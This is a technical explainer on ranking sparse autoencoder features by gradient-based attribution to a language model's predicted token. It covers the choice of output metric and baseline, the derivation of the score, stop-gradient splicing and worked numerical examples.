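# Ranking Sparse Features by Gradient-Based Attribution to a Language Model's Next Token

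## Sparse features and what it means for one to drive a prediction

Ranking sparse features by attribution is a technique from mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies how trained neural networks compute their outputs. Researchers apply it to language models, the networks behind chatbots, which predict what comes next in a text. For one prompt and one predicted word, the technique ranks the internal patterns, called sparse features, that contributed most to the prediction. Researchers use these rankings to find out why a model gave a wrong or harmful answer and to choose which part of its computation to change.

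### From text to a predicted token

A language model works on tokens, which are chunks of text from a fixed vocabulary, often a short word, sometimes a fragment of a word or a punctuation mark. The model's final output is one number, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) describes logits as unnormalized scores for which token is likely to come next. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the sum of the results. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 5 to every logit leaves them unchanged. A token whose logit is 1 higher than another's is about 2.7 times as probable.

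Between the text and the logits sits a stack of layers. At every token position the model keeps a running vector, the residual stream, which is a list of 512 numbers in the small research model Pythia-70M and of several thousand in large models. A layer does not overwrite this vector. It computes something from it and adds the result back, so that, leaving out some rescaling, *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) can write one layer's update as a plain sum:

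new vector = old vector + attention output + feed-forward output

After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector by an "unembedding" matrix to get the logits. Because the vector is a sum of contributions, a researcher can pause the model partway through, subtract a piece of the vector, and run the remaining layers on the result.

Attention is the part of a layer that moves information between positions. Each of its many parallel heads gives a weight to every position up to the current one and copies information from the heavily weighted ones. Sawant and Krejčí give the example of a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later repeats "Aunt". A head matches the second "Aunt" with the first and copies the word that followed it, which lets the model predict "Sally". Something the model computed on the third token can therefore determine what it predicts after the three-hundredth. The feed-forward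 part, also called the MLP, works on one position at a time (*Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, 2025).

The gradient of an output with respect to some internal quantity is the rate at which the output changes when that quantity changes a little. If the logit of "Paris" has a gradient of 0.3 with respect to some activation, raising the activation by 0.1 raises the logit by about 0.03. Backpropagation, which is also used to train networks, computes the gradients for every internal quantity in one backward pass through the model. A gradient describes only small changes, so using it to predict the effect of a large one assumes that the slope stays roughly the same throughout the change.

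### Sparse autoencoders

A network's neurons, the individual numbers inside its layers, are poor units to rank because they are hard to interpret. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. They suspect the cause is superposition, in which the network represents more patterns than it has neurons by giving each pattern its own combination of neurons. This works tolerably well as long as few patterns are present at once.

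A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, much simpler network that researchers train to undo this mixing. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, write the result as

x = Σᵢ fᵢvᵢ + b + ε

where

- x is the activation vector under study, for instance the residual stream at one layer and one token position;
- vᵢ is the decoder direction of feature i, a fixed vector as long as x that the SAE learned in training;
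- fᵢ is the activation of feature i on this token, a single number that is zero on most tokens;
- b is a constant vector, the same for every token;
- ε is the SAE error term, the part of x that the rest of the sum misses.

The SAE's encoder computes the activations fᵢ from x by multiplying by a learned matrix, adding a constant and setting most of the results to zero. The decoder then adds up the directions. Training reduces the error while keeping few features active. Bricken and colleagues limit the number of active features by penalizing the size of the activations, whereas a TopK SAE keeps only the k features with the largest positive scores and sets the others to zero (Li, 2026, *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*).

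The equation holds exactly only because ε is defined as whatever the other terms leave out. In the SAEs of Marks and colleagues, ε accounted for 1 to 15 percent of the variance of x, and this missing part may still matter for a given prediction. They therefore treat ε as a separate item alongside the features. If it ranks near the top, the dictionary (the full set of learned directions) has missed something that mattered.

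Sparse features are easier to read than the residual stream partly because few are active at once. OpenAI's SAEs for GPT-2 keep 32 features active per token, according to *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026), whereas the smallest GPT-2 has 768 numbers in its residual stream, practically all of them non-zero. Each feature also tends to have one meaning. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) had a language model describe each feature from texts that activate it, then checked how well the description predicted the feature's activation on other texts. Features scored far better than neurons on average, though the advantage shrank in later layers and almost vanished in the last. Scores also varied widely between features, so some descriptions will be bad. The first five features in one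 dictionary scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19, where 1 would be a perfect prediction.

### Removing a feature

A feature drives a prediction to the extent that removing it changes the prediction. To measure this by ablation, a researcher first picks an output metric, a single number to explain, such as the logit of the predicted token. The researcher runs the model once as normal, then runs it again and subtracts the feature's contribution fᵢvᵢ from x at the chosen layer and position. All later layers recompute their outputs from the altered vector. The feature's effect is the metric with the feature minus the metric without it, so a positive number means that the feature raised the metric. (Marks and colleagues subtract in the opposite order, which flips the sign.) Subtracting from the original vector leaves the error term ε in place. Replacing x with the SAE's edited reconstruction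 deletes ε as well, so the researcher can't tell which deletion changed the metric.

Cunningham and colleagues found a dictionary feature that is active almost only on apostrophes. When they removed it, the largest drop was in the logit for "s", the token that follows the apostrophe in possessives and in words like "let's".

Most cases are less clear-cut, and a feature can affect a prediction without changing which word ranks first. Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, looked for SAE features whose activation predicts that Google's small Gemma 3 models will get a multiple-choice question wrong. They then altered these features one at a time, setting each to zero or to its average, or turning it up. Alterations on the question and the answer options moved the gap between the logits of the correct answer and the strongest wrong one by 0.187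 on average, against 0.146 for randomly chosen active features. The alterations corrected 0.189 percent of the model's wrong answers, against 0.058 percent for the random features. The chosen features had more effect than random ones, but even features that predicted mistakes very well had little effect on them, so correlation with an outcome is not enough to make a feature a "driver" in the sense used here.

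The definition also differs from attribution in the older sense. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, define attribution as splitting one prediction into contributions, and distinguish it from the causal question of how the prediction would change under an intervention. For most data, the causal question is hard to answer because nobody can rerun the world with one fact changed. But anyone with access to a language model's weights can change a sparse feature and rerun the model, so the feature's attribution score is an estimate they can check.

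### Why an estimate is necessary

Ablating every feature takes a lot of compute, because each ablation needs its own forward pass and dictionaries are large. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, typically use an SAE with two million features at OpenAI, and rule out a separate pass for each because it would take too much compute. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet.

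These totals overstate the problem a little, because a feature whose activation is already zero doesn't need a run when ablation means setting activations to zero. Dupre la Tour and Mossing cannot use this shortcut. They measure how far the activation vector points along each decoder direction and replace that value with its average, and the value is almost never exactly average already. Even with the shortcut, a 100-token prompt with 32 active features per token and SAEs at all 12 layers of the smallest GPT-2 takes 38,400 runs, and a study usually needs hundreds of prompts.

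One backward pass gives the slope of the metric with respect to every feature at every position, which avoids ablating each feature separately. Multiplying a feature's slope by its activation estimates how much the metric would fall if the feature were removed. Because a gradient is local, this estimate can be wrong when removing the feature is a large change. Li tested how well derivatives predict the change in the next layer's features when one feature is set to zero. Using a pair of public SAEs for Pythia-70M, Li found a median relative error of 0.739, largely because the prediction holds the set of active features fixed, while the actual set changes. The test did not measure effects on the final output, where errors may matter differently.

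### Origins of the method

Gradient-based attribution comes from image recognition. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) ranked the pixels of a picture by their influence on a network's score for a class such as "dog". If the score were a weighted sum of the pixels, the weights would show each pixel's influence. A deep network is not a weighted sum, but near any particular picture a weighted sum approximates it, and the weights of that approximation are the gradient. One backward pass computes the gradient for every pixel. Simonyan et al. used only the size of the gradient and ignored the pixel's brightness.

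Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just a Black Box*, noted that multiplying the gradient by the input improves gradient-based saliency maps a good deal, because the product is a linear estimate of how the output would change if the input were ablated, or set to zero. They also warned that a unit that is switched off has a gradient of zero but can still carry information, and proposed a different method to deal with this.

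Nanda took this step for language models in *Attribution Patching*, a blog post that Marks and colleagues date to 2022. Interpretability researchers were already using activation patching, which runs a model on two nearly identical prompts, such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to" and the same sentence with Mary as the giver. It then copies single activations from one run into the other to see which ones flip the answer, using one forward pass per copied activation. Nanda replaced the copying with a gradient estimate that covers all activations with two forward passes and one backward pass. The post estimates that this takes about 30,000 times less computation for GPT-2 XL, which has 1,200 attention heads, on a 100-token prompt. It presents the method as a way to generate hypotheses and recommends checking the top results with activation patching.

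Syed, Rager and Conmy, in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, then found that attribution patching, which takes little compute, was better than existing automatic methods at locating the parts of a model responsible for a task. Marks and colleagues applied it to sparse features by treating feature activations and error terms as parts of the model and computing gradients for them. On a grammar task, fewer than 100 of these features and error terms accounted for most of the model's performance, whereas it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half.

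### Active, able to matter, and responsible

Features can be ranked by activation, by gradient, or by the product of the two, and each ranking measures something different. Sorting by activation shows which features are most strongly present in the text. Sorting by gradient shows which features would change the output most if they increased, including features that are at zero on this prompt and so played no part in the output. Sorting by the product, called attribution, estimates which features were responsible for the output. Dupre la Tour and Mossing distinguish the last two in almost these terms. They say the gradient finds features that could cause a given output, which makes it suitable for choosing features to increase, while attribution finds features that did cause it. For the same reason, they think it best to compute attribution on text the model itself produced, since the model's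 features did not cause text that someone else wrote.

A strongly active feature can have almost no direct effect on the output. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, studied steering, which means adding to a feature's activation to change what the model writes. In Google's Gemma 2 models, they found a feature in layer 8 that responds to the word "primary". Raising it moderately did nothing recognizable, and raising it a lot made the model write "school school school", as though continuing from "primary". In contrast, the tokens that most activate a feature in layer 22 are not hair words, yet raising it produced fluent sentences about a girl's hair. Few of the features they sampled both mirrored the input and promoted particular output words. The first kind was common in early layers and the second in late ones. However, the "primary" feature did affect the output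 by promoting "school" rather than its own word, so a ranking for the token "school" could properly place it high.

*Beyond Input Activations* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the choice of list matters. The experiment used reading-comprehension questions that a Gemma 2 model with 9 billion parameters answered correctly, and zeroed features at every token of the prompt. Removing the ten features with the highest average activation left 92 percent of the answers exactly right, compared with 51 percent for the ten with the highest average of activation times gradient. With only one feature removed, the figures were 95 and 80 percent.

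## Choosing the output to explain and the baseline to compare with

Before computing any gradient, a researcher has to choose an output metric and a baseline. The baseline is the value that a feature takes in the hypothetical run "without" it, which need not be zero. For a feature with activation f and baseline r, the attribution score is

score = (f − r) × (slope of the metric with respect to f)

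When the baseline r is 0, a feature's attribution score is its activation times the gradient. The metric determines the gradient, and the baseline determines the difference in activation that the gradient is multiplied by, so changing either can reorder the ranking.

### The output metric

Suppose a model reads "The Eiffel Tower is in" and predicts "Paris". The simplest metric is the logit of "Paris", but a feature that adds 3 to every logit scores 3 without changing any probability, and a feature that only lowers the logit of "Rome" scores 0 even though it makes "Paris" more likely. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) points out that adding the same function of the input to every logit of a classifier can change the logits' gradients arbitrarily while leaving the training loss and its gradients the same. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024),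 in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, call the raw logit "somewhat unprincipled" for this reason, though they find that it tends to work in practice. Subtracting the mean logit over the vocabulary from each logit removes the part they share.

The logit difference is the target token's logit minus that of a rival, such as "Paris" minus "Rome". Anything that raises both logits equally cancels out, and a feature that suppresses the rival gets credit for doing so. The difference equals the logarithm of the odds between the two tokens, as *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) notes, so a difference of 5 means the model assigns "Paris" about 148 times the probability of "Rome". Marks and colleagues subtract log-probabilities instead, which gives the same number because the softmax divides both exponentiated logits by the same sum. *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive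 Explanations* (2022) takes the gradient of this difference to explain why a model predicted one word rather than another, and calls the rival a "foil".

A logit difference can cancel the effect we want to explain. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, also use the sentences about John and Mary, where the right answer is "Mary". They consider a hypothetical attention head that raises the logits of all names. Subtracting the logit of "John" cancels this head's effect, which is appropriate when explaining how the model chose between the two names. But it hides one of the causes when explaining why the model predicted a name rather than "the".

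The choice of rival matters too. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) use the logit difference in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, but concede that no metric is perfect, because the metric defines the task. If there are many plausible rivals, a researcher can average them or take the strongest. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) ablated SAE features while Gemma-2-2B named the first letter of a word, and used the logit of the correct letter minus the average logit of the 25 others. They point out that subtracting the largest wrong logit would also detect when the model switches to one particular wrong letter. The two versions gave nearly identical curves when used to measure how often a narrow feature fires in place of a broader one.

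Heimersheim and Nanda also warn that the logit difference can mislead when an experiment starts from a run in which the model favours the wrong answer. Any damage that makes the model less certain lowers the wrong answer's logit and so raises the logit difference, which can look like a contribution to the right answer. They recommend checking the two logits separately.

The log-probability needs no named rival. With z for logits and t for the target token,

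log pₜ = zₜ − log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Its slope with respect to a feature is

slope of log pₜ = slope of zₜ − Σⱼ pⱼ × (slope of zⱼ)

that is, the slope of the target's logit minus the average slope of all the logits, weighted by probability. The target is itself part of that average. Taking it out gives an equivalent form that is easier to interpret:

slope of log pₜ = (1 − pₜ) × (slope of zₜ − weighted average slope of the other logits)

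The gradient of the target's log-probability equals the gradient of the target's logit minus a weighted average of the other tokens' logit gradients, all multiplied by one minus the target's probability. The weights are the other tokens' probabilities, rescaled to add up to 1. If the target is a name, attribution to the log-probability credits a feature that promotes names in general, as long as some of the competing probability is on words that are not names. It doesn't distinguish a feature that promotes the target from one that suppresses its competitors.

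### Saturation of the log-probability

The factor 1 − pₜ shrinks every score when the model is confident in the target token. Suppose the target has a single rival, and two features each add 5 to the gap between the two tokens' logits, with nothing else affecting the gap.

| Features present | Gap | Probability of the target | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 10 | 0.99995 | −0.000045 |
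| One | 5 | 0.993 | −0.0067 |
| Neither | 0 | 0.5 | −0.69 |

With the logit difference as the output, each feature scores 5, and removing either one lowers the logit difference by exactly 5. With the log-probability, the slope when both features are present is 1 − 0.999955, or about 0.000045, so each feature scores 5 times that, about 0.00023. Removing one feature lowers the log-probability by about 0.0067, roughly 30 times its score. Removing both lowers it by about 0.69, roughly 1,500 times the sum of their scores. The softmax alone causes these mismatches, even without saturation inside the network.

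Within one prompt, the shrinking doesn't change the order of the features, because every feature's slope carries the same factor 1 − pₜ. With a single rival, the log-probability and the logit difference therefore give the same ranking. The shrinking causes problems when a researcher compares scores between prompts, averages them, or discards everything below a fixed cutoff. A prompt on which the model gives the target a probability of 0.5 has a factor about 11,000 times as large as the prompt in the example, so an average over many prompts mostly describes the ones on which the model was unsure. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, divide the answer's log-probability by its standard deviation within each task. This puts tasks on a common scale but doesn't correct for differences in confidence between prompts of the same task.

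Using the plain probability as the metric adds a further factor of pₜ, so the slope also approaches zero when the target is very unlikely. Zhang and Nanda found that measuring probability can hide important heads. In the task with John and Mary, some attention heads in GPT-2 small push against the correct name. To find heads with unusually large effects, Zhang and Nanda patched single heads' outputs from the original sentence into a run on an altered one. On the altered sentence, the original answer had an average probability of only 0.03, so patching a head could lower it by at most 0.03 on average, and the search missed one of the two opposing heads. With the logit difference, it found both. The metric also affected where they located factual knowledge in GPT-2 XL. When they restored the outputs of feed-forward layers, the effects at the last token of the subject's name were 4.33 times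 those at its middle tokens when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times when measured by the logit difference.

For small changes, the metric hardly affects the accuracy of the gradient estimate. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) reports a relative error of 38.9 percent on the logit difference and 40.9 percent on the log-probability. The choice of metric in that experiment therefore mainly changed what was being explained, though the worked example shows that the metric can also affect accuracy when the model is very confident. Heimersheim and Nanda advise computing several metrics, and they trust the logit difference most where the results disagree. For a gradient-based ranking, each extra metric requires one more backward pass.

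### The baseline

A baseline of zero represents removing the feature. Zero is much easier to justify as a baseline for sparse features than for attention heads and neurons. A typical sparse feature is zero on most tokens, so the model has often run without it, and removing it leaves the SAE's constant vector b in place. Many researchers object to a zero baseline for attention heads and neurons. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls it arbitrary because there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral state for these parts.

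A baseline of zero can give high scores to features that are always on. Suppose a feature has an activation of about 20 on nearly every token of every text and 21 on this one, and the metric's slope with respect to it is 0.1. With a baseline of zero, the feature scores 2.1 and may top the list, on this prompt and on every other prompt where the slope is similar. The score may be a fair estimate of how much the metric would fall if the feature were removed, but it doesn't help to explain why this prompt led to this token.

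Using a dataset mean, the feature's average activation over many texts, as the baseline addresses that problem. The score then estimates how much the metric changed because the feature was above or below its usual level. The always-on feature scores (21 − 20) × 0.1 = 0.1 and drops down the list. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, describe this effect for whole components. Replacing an activation with its mean removes the information that varies between the texts and preserves whatever is constant across them. The choice of texts therefore matters, because an average over news articles removes different information from an average over Python code.

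A drawback of using the mean for sparse features is that it also changes the positions where the feature is inactive. Guo and colleagues examined 548 feature-task pairs where ablating the feature to zero had a non-negligible estimated effect. In 213 of them, the feature never fired at the last token of the prompt, so setting it to zero changed nothing there. With mean ablation, there were no pairs where the last token was unchanged, because the ablation inserted a little of the feature there too.

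Replacing a feature's activations with its mean inserts a small activation wherever the feature is off, and these insertions add up. For example, a feature that fires on one token in a hundred with an activation of 8 has a mean of 0.08. In a 1,000-token prompt where it fires once, the summed difference from the mean is 8 − 1,000 × 0.08 = −72. If the slope were 0.1 at every position, the feature would score −7.2 in total, although its one activation raised the metric by 0.8. The negative score correctly compares the prompt with one where the feature is slightly on everywhere, but few people mean to make that comparison.

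A position-specific mean averages the feature separately at each position in the prompt. It makes sense only when prompts share a template, so that the fourth token, for example, is always the second person's name. Marks and colleagues use it when they test how much of a model's performance a set of features preserves. With this baseline, a feature that is always on at one position, such as the slot for a name, scores close to zero there, whereas with a dataset mean it would get credit just for being in its usual place. The position-specific mean also keeps the first token's unusual activations out of the average for other positions.

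The last option is the feature's value on a contrasting prompt, which differs from the original in one respect. Marks and colleagues compare "The teacher" with "The teachers" to find out how a model chooses between "is" and "are". A feature with the same activation on both prompts scores zero, however large the activation. A feature that is absent from the original can score highly, which is impossible with a baseline of zero. If a feature for plural nouns has an activation of 0 on "The teacher" and 6 on "The teachers", and each unit of activation lowers the metric for "is" over "are" by 0.2, its score is (0 − 6) × (−0.2) = 1.2, which means that the absence of a plural noun helped to produce "is".

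Mueller and colleagues prefer contrasting prompts because they set each component to a value that the model really produces. However, the results depend heavily on which prompts are contrasted. Heimersheim and Nanda compare "Angela Merkel is the leader of" with "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between these prompts finds the parts of the model that distinguish the two people, but not the parts that register that the answer should be a country, since these do the same thing on both. Similarly, when Zhang and Nanda altered the second "John", they found at most one of the three heads that copy the answer into the output. When they altered the two names at the start of the sentence, almost every variant of the method found all three. Contrasting pairs also take work to write. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, note that the two prompts typically share all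 but a few tokens, and that suitable pairs may be hard or impossible to construct for more general behaviours. When Marks and colleagues have only single prompts, they use zero as the baseline instead.

### When zero and mean ablation disagree

In an online forum post, an independent researcher reported that zero ablation and mean ablation gave conflicting results for a feature in an SAE trained on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The feature fires when a word recurs within a short stretch of text. To find out which attention head drives it, the researcher ablated the layer's heads one at a time on 2,000 prompts in which a pair of tokens appears and the first of the pair then returns. Setting the output of head 3 to zero cut the feature's activation by 57 percent, which seemed to show that this one head drove the feature. Replacing the output with its average over the prompts instead raised the activation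 by 7 percent. For three of the four heads in the reported comparison, zero ablation lowered the activation and mean ablation raised it slightly. The two methods agreed on another feature, whose activation fell by about 30 percent under either method when the researcher ablated head 6.

The researcher's explanation is that the head never outputs exactly zero in normal use, so zeroing it disturbs the model in unpredictable ways. Another possibility is that head 3 wrote much the same signal on all 2,000 prompts, since they all contained the same kind of repetition. The average came from those prompts, so it would include that signal, and the ablation would leave it in place. Both numbers could then be right, with the 57 percent measuring the head's whole contribution and the 7 percent only what varied from prompt to prompt. Averaging the head's output over ordinary text would help decide between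 the explanations. The case covers one layer of one model.

Li and Janson compared six ablation methods more systematically, using the attention heads and feed-forward blocks of GPT-2 small on the John-and-Mary task. They ranked these parts by the damage from ablating each one and checked how well each method's ranking agreed with the ranking from prompts with different names. The rank correlation was 0.590 for zero ablation, 0.825 for mean ablation, and 0.907, the highest, for their own method, which replaces a part's output with whichever constant does the least damage.

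They explain the differences by separating two kinds of harm. An ablation deletes information about the prompt, which is the effect the researcher wants to measure. The inserted value can also act as false information, which they call spoofing. Zero, the mean and the least harmful constant contain equally little information about the prompt, so any extra damage from zero or the mean must be spoofing. For the median part, the least harmful constant did only 11.1 percent as much damage as zero and 33.0 percent as much as the mean, so most of the damage measured by either standard method came from spoofing.

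In other experiments, the choice between zero and mean ablation made little difference. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the five attention heads most important for a set of school mathematics problems from Llama-3.1-8B. Performance fell by 40.6 points with zero ablation and 36.3 with mean ablation, a gap within the variation between runs. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) helps explain when the two methods agree. It ablated individual units in seven models and measured the drop in grammatical accuracy. The correlation between the drops from zero and mean ablation was 0.988 or higher in five models, but only 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT-2. In the five models, the units' average activations were close to zero, so both methods inserted nearly the same value. GPT-2's averages were often far from zero.

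The same reasoning applies to sparse features. At any position, the score with a baseline of zero minus the score with a baseline of r is exactly r × slope. For a feature that rarely fires, r is tiny, so the two scores are nearly equal wherever the feature is active. They differ more for features that are on most of the time. Because the simple score uses the same slope for every baseline, a researcher can compute both scores from one backward pass and examine the features that change rank.

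Sarpong and Commey argue that a ranking is meaningful only relative to choices like these, and that anyone who publishes a ranking should state the choices behind it. The table gives reasonable starting points.

| Question | Metric | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Why this token and not that one? | Logit difference from that rival | Zero |
| Why this token at all, when the model is unsure? | Log-probability | Zero |
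| Why this token at all, when the model is nearly certain? | Logit minus the average of all logits, or of the plausible rivals | Zero |
| What was unusual about this text? | Either of the above, by confidence | Dataset mean, at positions where the feature is active |
| Which features carry what varies between prompts with the same template? | Logit difference between two possible answers | Position-specific mean |
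| Which features respond to one changed detail? | Logit difference between the two prompts' answers | Value on the contrasting prompt |

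## Computing the scores step by step

An attribution score estimates how much the metric would change if one feature changed at one layer and token position while the rest of the vector there stayed the same. The estimate uses a first-order Taylor expansion, which approximates a curved function near a point by a straight line with the same slope.

### Deriving the formula

Let x be the activation vector at the chosen layer and position, and let m(x) be the metric that the remaining layers produce from it. Moving feature i from its activation fᵢ to a baseline rᵢ shifts x along the feature's decoder direction vᵢ:

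x′ = x − (fᵢ − rᵢ)vᵢ

Let g be the gradient of m with respect to x, a vector as long as x that holds one slope per entry. The expansion around x gives

m(x′) ≈ m(x) − (fᵢ − rᵢ)(g · vᵢ)

where the dot product g · vᵢ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. Rearranging gives the attribution score:

sᵢ = (fᵢ − rᵢ)(g · vᵢ) ≈ m(x) − m(x′)

The score has the same units as the metric. If the metric is a logit difference, a score of 1.5 means the feature added about 1.5 to the difference. The estimate would be exact if m were linear in x.

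By the chain rule, one backward pass is enough for every feature. Raising fᵢ by one unit moves x by vᵢ, so the slope of the metric with respect to fᵢ is g · vᵢ. The vector vᵢ is fixed by the SAE and g is the same for every feature, so after the backward pass each slope takes only a dot product. The pass also produces a separate g for every token position, so it covers the whole prompt.

This works only because the expansion starts from the activations of the actual run. Shu and colleagues start their proof from the ablated activations instead, which strictly requires the gradient at the ablated point. That gradient differs for each feature, so each feature would need its own backward pass. They arrive at the same formula, and in practice it uses the gradient from the run with nothing ablated.

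The SAE's encoder determines fᵢ, and therefore how far an ablation moves x, but it has no effect on the slope because the output of the remaining layers depends only on the resulting vector. Guo and colleagues point out that this holds even for encoders with a sudden threshold, such as JumpReLU, which sets every activation below a learned cutoff to zero. For a TopK SAE, the score therefore estimates the effect of removing a feature without letting the next-strongest candidate take its place.

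The score also doesn't depend on how an SAE splits a feature's strength between its activation and the length of its decoder direction. Doubling the length and halving the activation leaves fᵢvᵢ and the score unchanged, but it would alter a ranking by activation alone or by gradient alone. Because the decoder directions in their SAEs differ in length, Templeton and colleagues multiply each activation by the length of its decoder direction and treat the direction as having length 1. Guo and colleagues do the same.

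Guo and colleagues state that the first-order effect of any edit is the dot product of the gradient with the change to the activations. Ablating a feature to zero changes x by −fᵢvᵢ, ablating it to its mean changes x by (rᵢ − fᵢ)vᵢ, and steering adds a chosen multiple of vᵢ to x. One gradient is therefore enough to estimate the effects of all three edits.

### The procedure

Marks and colleagues make the features part of the model's own computation, so that ordinary software for training neural networks computes their gradients. For one prompt and one SAE, the steps are:

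1. Choose the metric and baseline, and load an SAE that someone trained on this layer of this model.
2. Run the model up to the chosen layer and take the vector x at every token position.
3. Encode x to get the activations fᵢ, then decode them to get the reconstruction x̂ = Σᵢ fᵢvᵢ + b.
4. Compute the error term ε = x − x̂ and mark it as a constant.
5. Put x̂ + ε in place of x and run the remaining layers.
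6. Compute the metric and backpropagate, saving the slope for every feature at every position, and g.
7. Multiply each slope by fᵢ − rᵢ to get the feature scores, and compute g · ε as the score of the error term.
8. Set aside the first token, whose activations are often abnormally large, then combine the remaining positions and sort.

Step 5 splices the SAE into the model without changing the output, because x̂ + ε equals x. Comparing the logits with those of an unmodified run is therefore a quick test of the code. Leaving out ε, as Shu and colleagues do, changes the output, and the gradients are then those of a model that runs on the SAE's imperfect reconstruction.

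SAELens' *Usage Guide*, the manual for an open-source library of SAE tools, describes a setting that adds the error term back. It also warns that TransformerLens, a library many researchers use to load models, alters a model's activations by default, whereas most SAEs are trained on the raw activations. The guide recommends loading the model without this processing.

### Stop-gradients and pass-through gradients

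Step 4 marks ε as a constant because otherwise every feature's gradient would be zero. If the code computes ε as x − x̂ without marking it constant, the later layers receive x̂ + (x − x̂). When fᵢ rises by a small amount δ, the first x̂ rises by δvᵢ and the bracket falls by δvᵢ, so the sum stays the same and the gradient is zero. A stop-gradient makes the software treat a quantity as fixed during the backward pass. With a stop-gradient on the bracket, only the first x̂ responds to fᵢ, and the gradient is g · vᵢ.

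*Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (Elimadi, 2026) uses a different splice with the same effect. It adds x̂ to x and then subtracts a stop-gradient copy of x̂. The two x̂ terms cancel in value, so the later layers receive x, but gradients still reach the features through the first term.

The stop-gradient on ε creates a new problem when several layers have SAEs. To reach an early layer's features, the backward pass has to go through the later layer's SAE. Because ε is treated as a constant, the gradient can only flow through x̂, and therefore through the later SAE's decoder and encoder. Suppose an early feature pushes the later layer's vector in a direction that none of the later SAE's active features can express. The push still reaches the model's output through ε, but the backward pass leaves out that path, so the early feature gets a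 score of zero.

Marks and colleagues solve this with a pass-through gradient. During the backward pass, they replace the gradient at the copy of x before the SAE with the gradient at the copy after it. Earlier layers then receive the same gradient as they would in the unmodified model. In Elimadi's splice, x itself remains in the sum, so earlier layers receive the full gradient, plus an extra contribution through the SAE unless the code blocks it. The extra contribution doesn't affect Elimadi's scores, because they come from a single SAE at one layer of GPT-2 small.

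Someone who needs only a ranking can skip splicing and instead run the unmodified model, save x and g at each layer of interest, encode x separately and compute (fᵢ − rᵢ)(g · vᵢ). Marks and colleagues mention this alternative but do not use it. Templeton and colleagues used it to compute their scores on Claude 3 Sonnet from the gradient at the residual stream. Splicing is useful when the features have to be variables inside the model, for instance to estimate how strongly an early feature affects a later one.

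### A worked example

Take an activation vector with only three entries, and suppose the gradient is g = (0.5, −0.2, 0.01). Features A, B and C point along the three axes and have activations of 3, 2 and 10. Feature D points along (0.93, −0.37, 0), almost the same direction as g, but is inactive. With a baseline of zero, the scores are:

| Feature | Decoder direction | Activation | Slope (g · v) | Score |
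|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0, 0) | 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| B | (0, 1, 0) | 2 | −0.2 | −0.4 |
| C | (0, 0, 1) | 10 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| D | (0.93, −0.37, 0) | 0 | 0.539 | 0 |

C ranks first by activation, D by gradient and A by score. C is by far the most active feature, but removing it would lower the metric by only about 0.1. Adding a unit of D would raise the metric more than adding a unit of any other feature, but D did not contribute to this output. Removing B would raise the metric by about 0.4.

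With a baseline of zero, the scores at one position always satisfy

Σᵢ sᵢ = g · Σᵢ fᵢvᵢ = g · (x̂ − b)

In the example, the scores add up to 1.2, and so does g · (3, 2, 10). Because x = x̂ + ε, multiplying the whole activation vector by the gradient gives

g · x = Σᵢ sᵢ + g · b + g · ε

so the constant vector b and the error term account for whatever the features leave over. If b were (0.2, 0.5, 1) and ε were (0.1, −0.3, 2), then g · b would be 0.01 and g · ε would be 0.13, for a total of 1.34. The error term would then rank above feature C. *Faithful Attribution in Vision Transformers via Feature-Gradient Gating*, which applies the method to image models, derives the same split between the reconstruction and the error: *Faithful Attribution in Vision Transformers via Feature-Gradient Gating* leaves out the constant vector and identifies g · ε as the part that the features miss.

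The identity can be used to test the code. If the scores do not add up to g · (x̂ − b), apart from rounding, the code has a mistake, such as a gradient from the wrong layer. The value g · x is a linear estimate of how much the logit difference would fall if the whole vector were set to zero, not the logit difference itself. A change that large is usually well outside the range where a linear estimate works.

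### The three rankings in real models

Templeton and colleagues gave Claude 3 Sonnet the prompt "Fact: The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is" and scored each feature by its attribution to the logit of "Sacramento" minus the logit of "Albany". The five features with the highest scores responded to Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers, which are plausible steps towards the answer. When features were ranked by activation instead, the Lakers feature came 70th, the California feature 97th and the Los Angeles feature 162nd.

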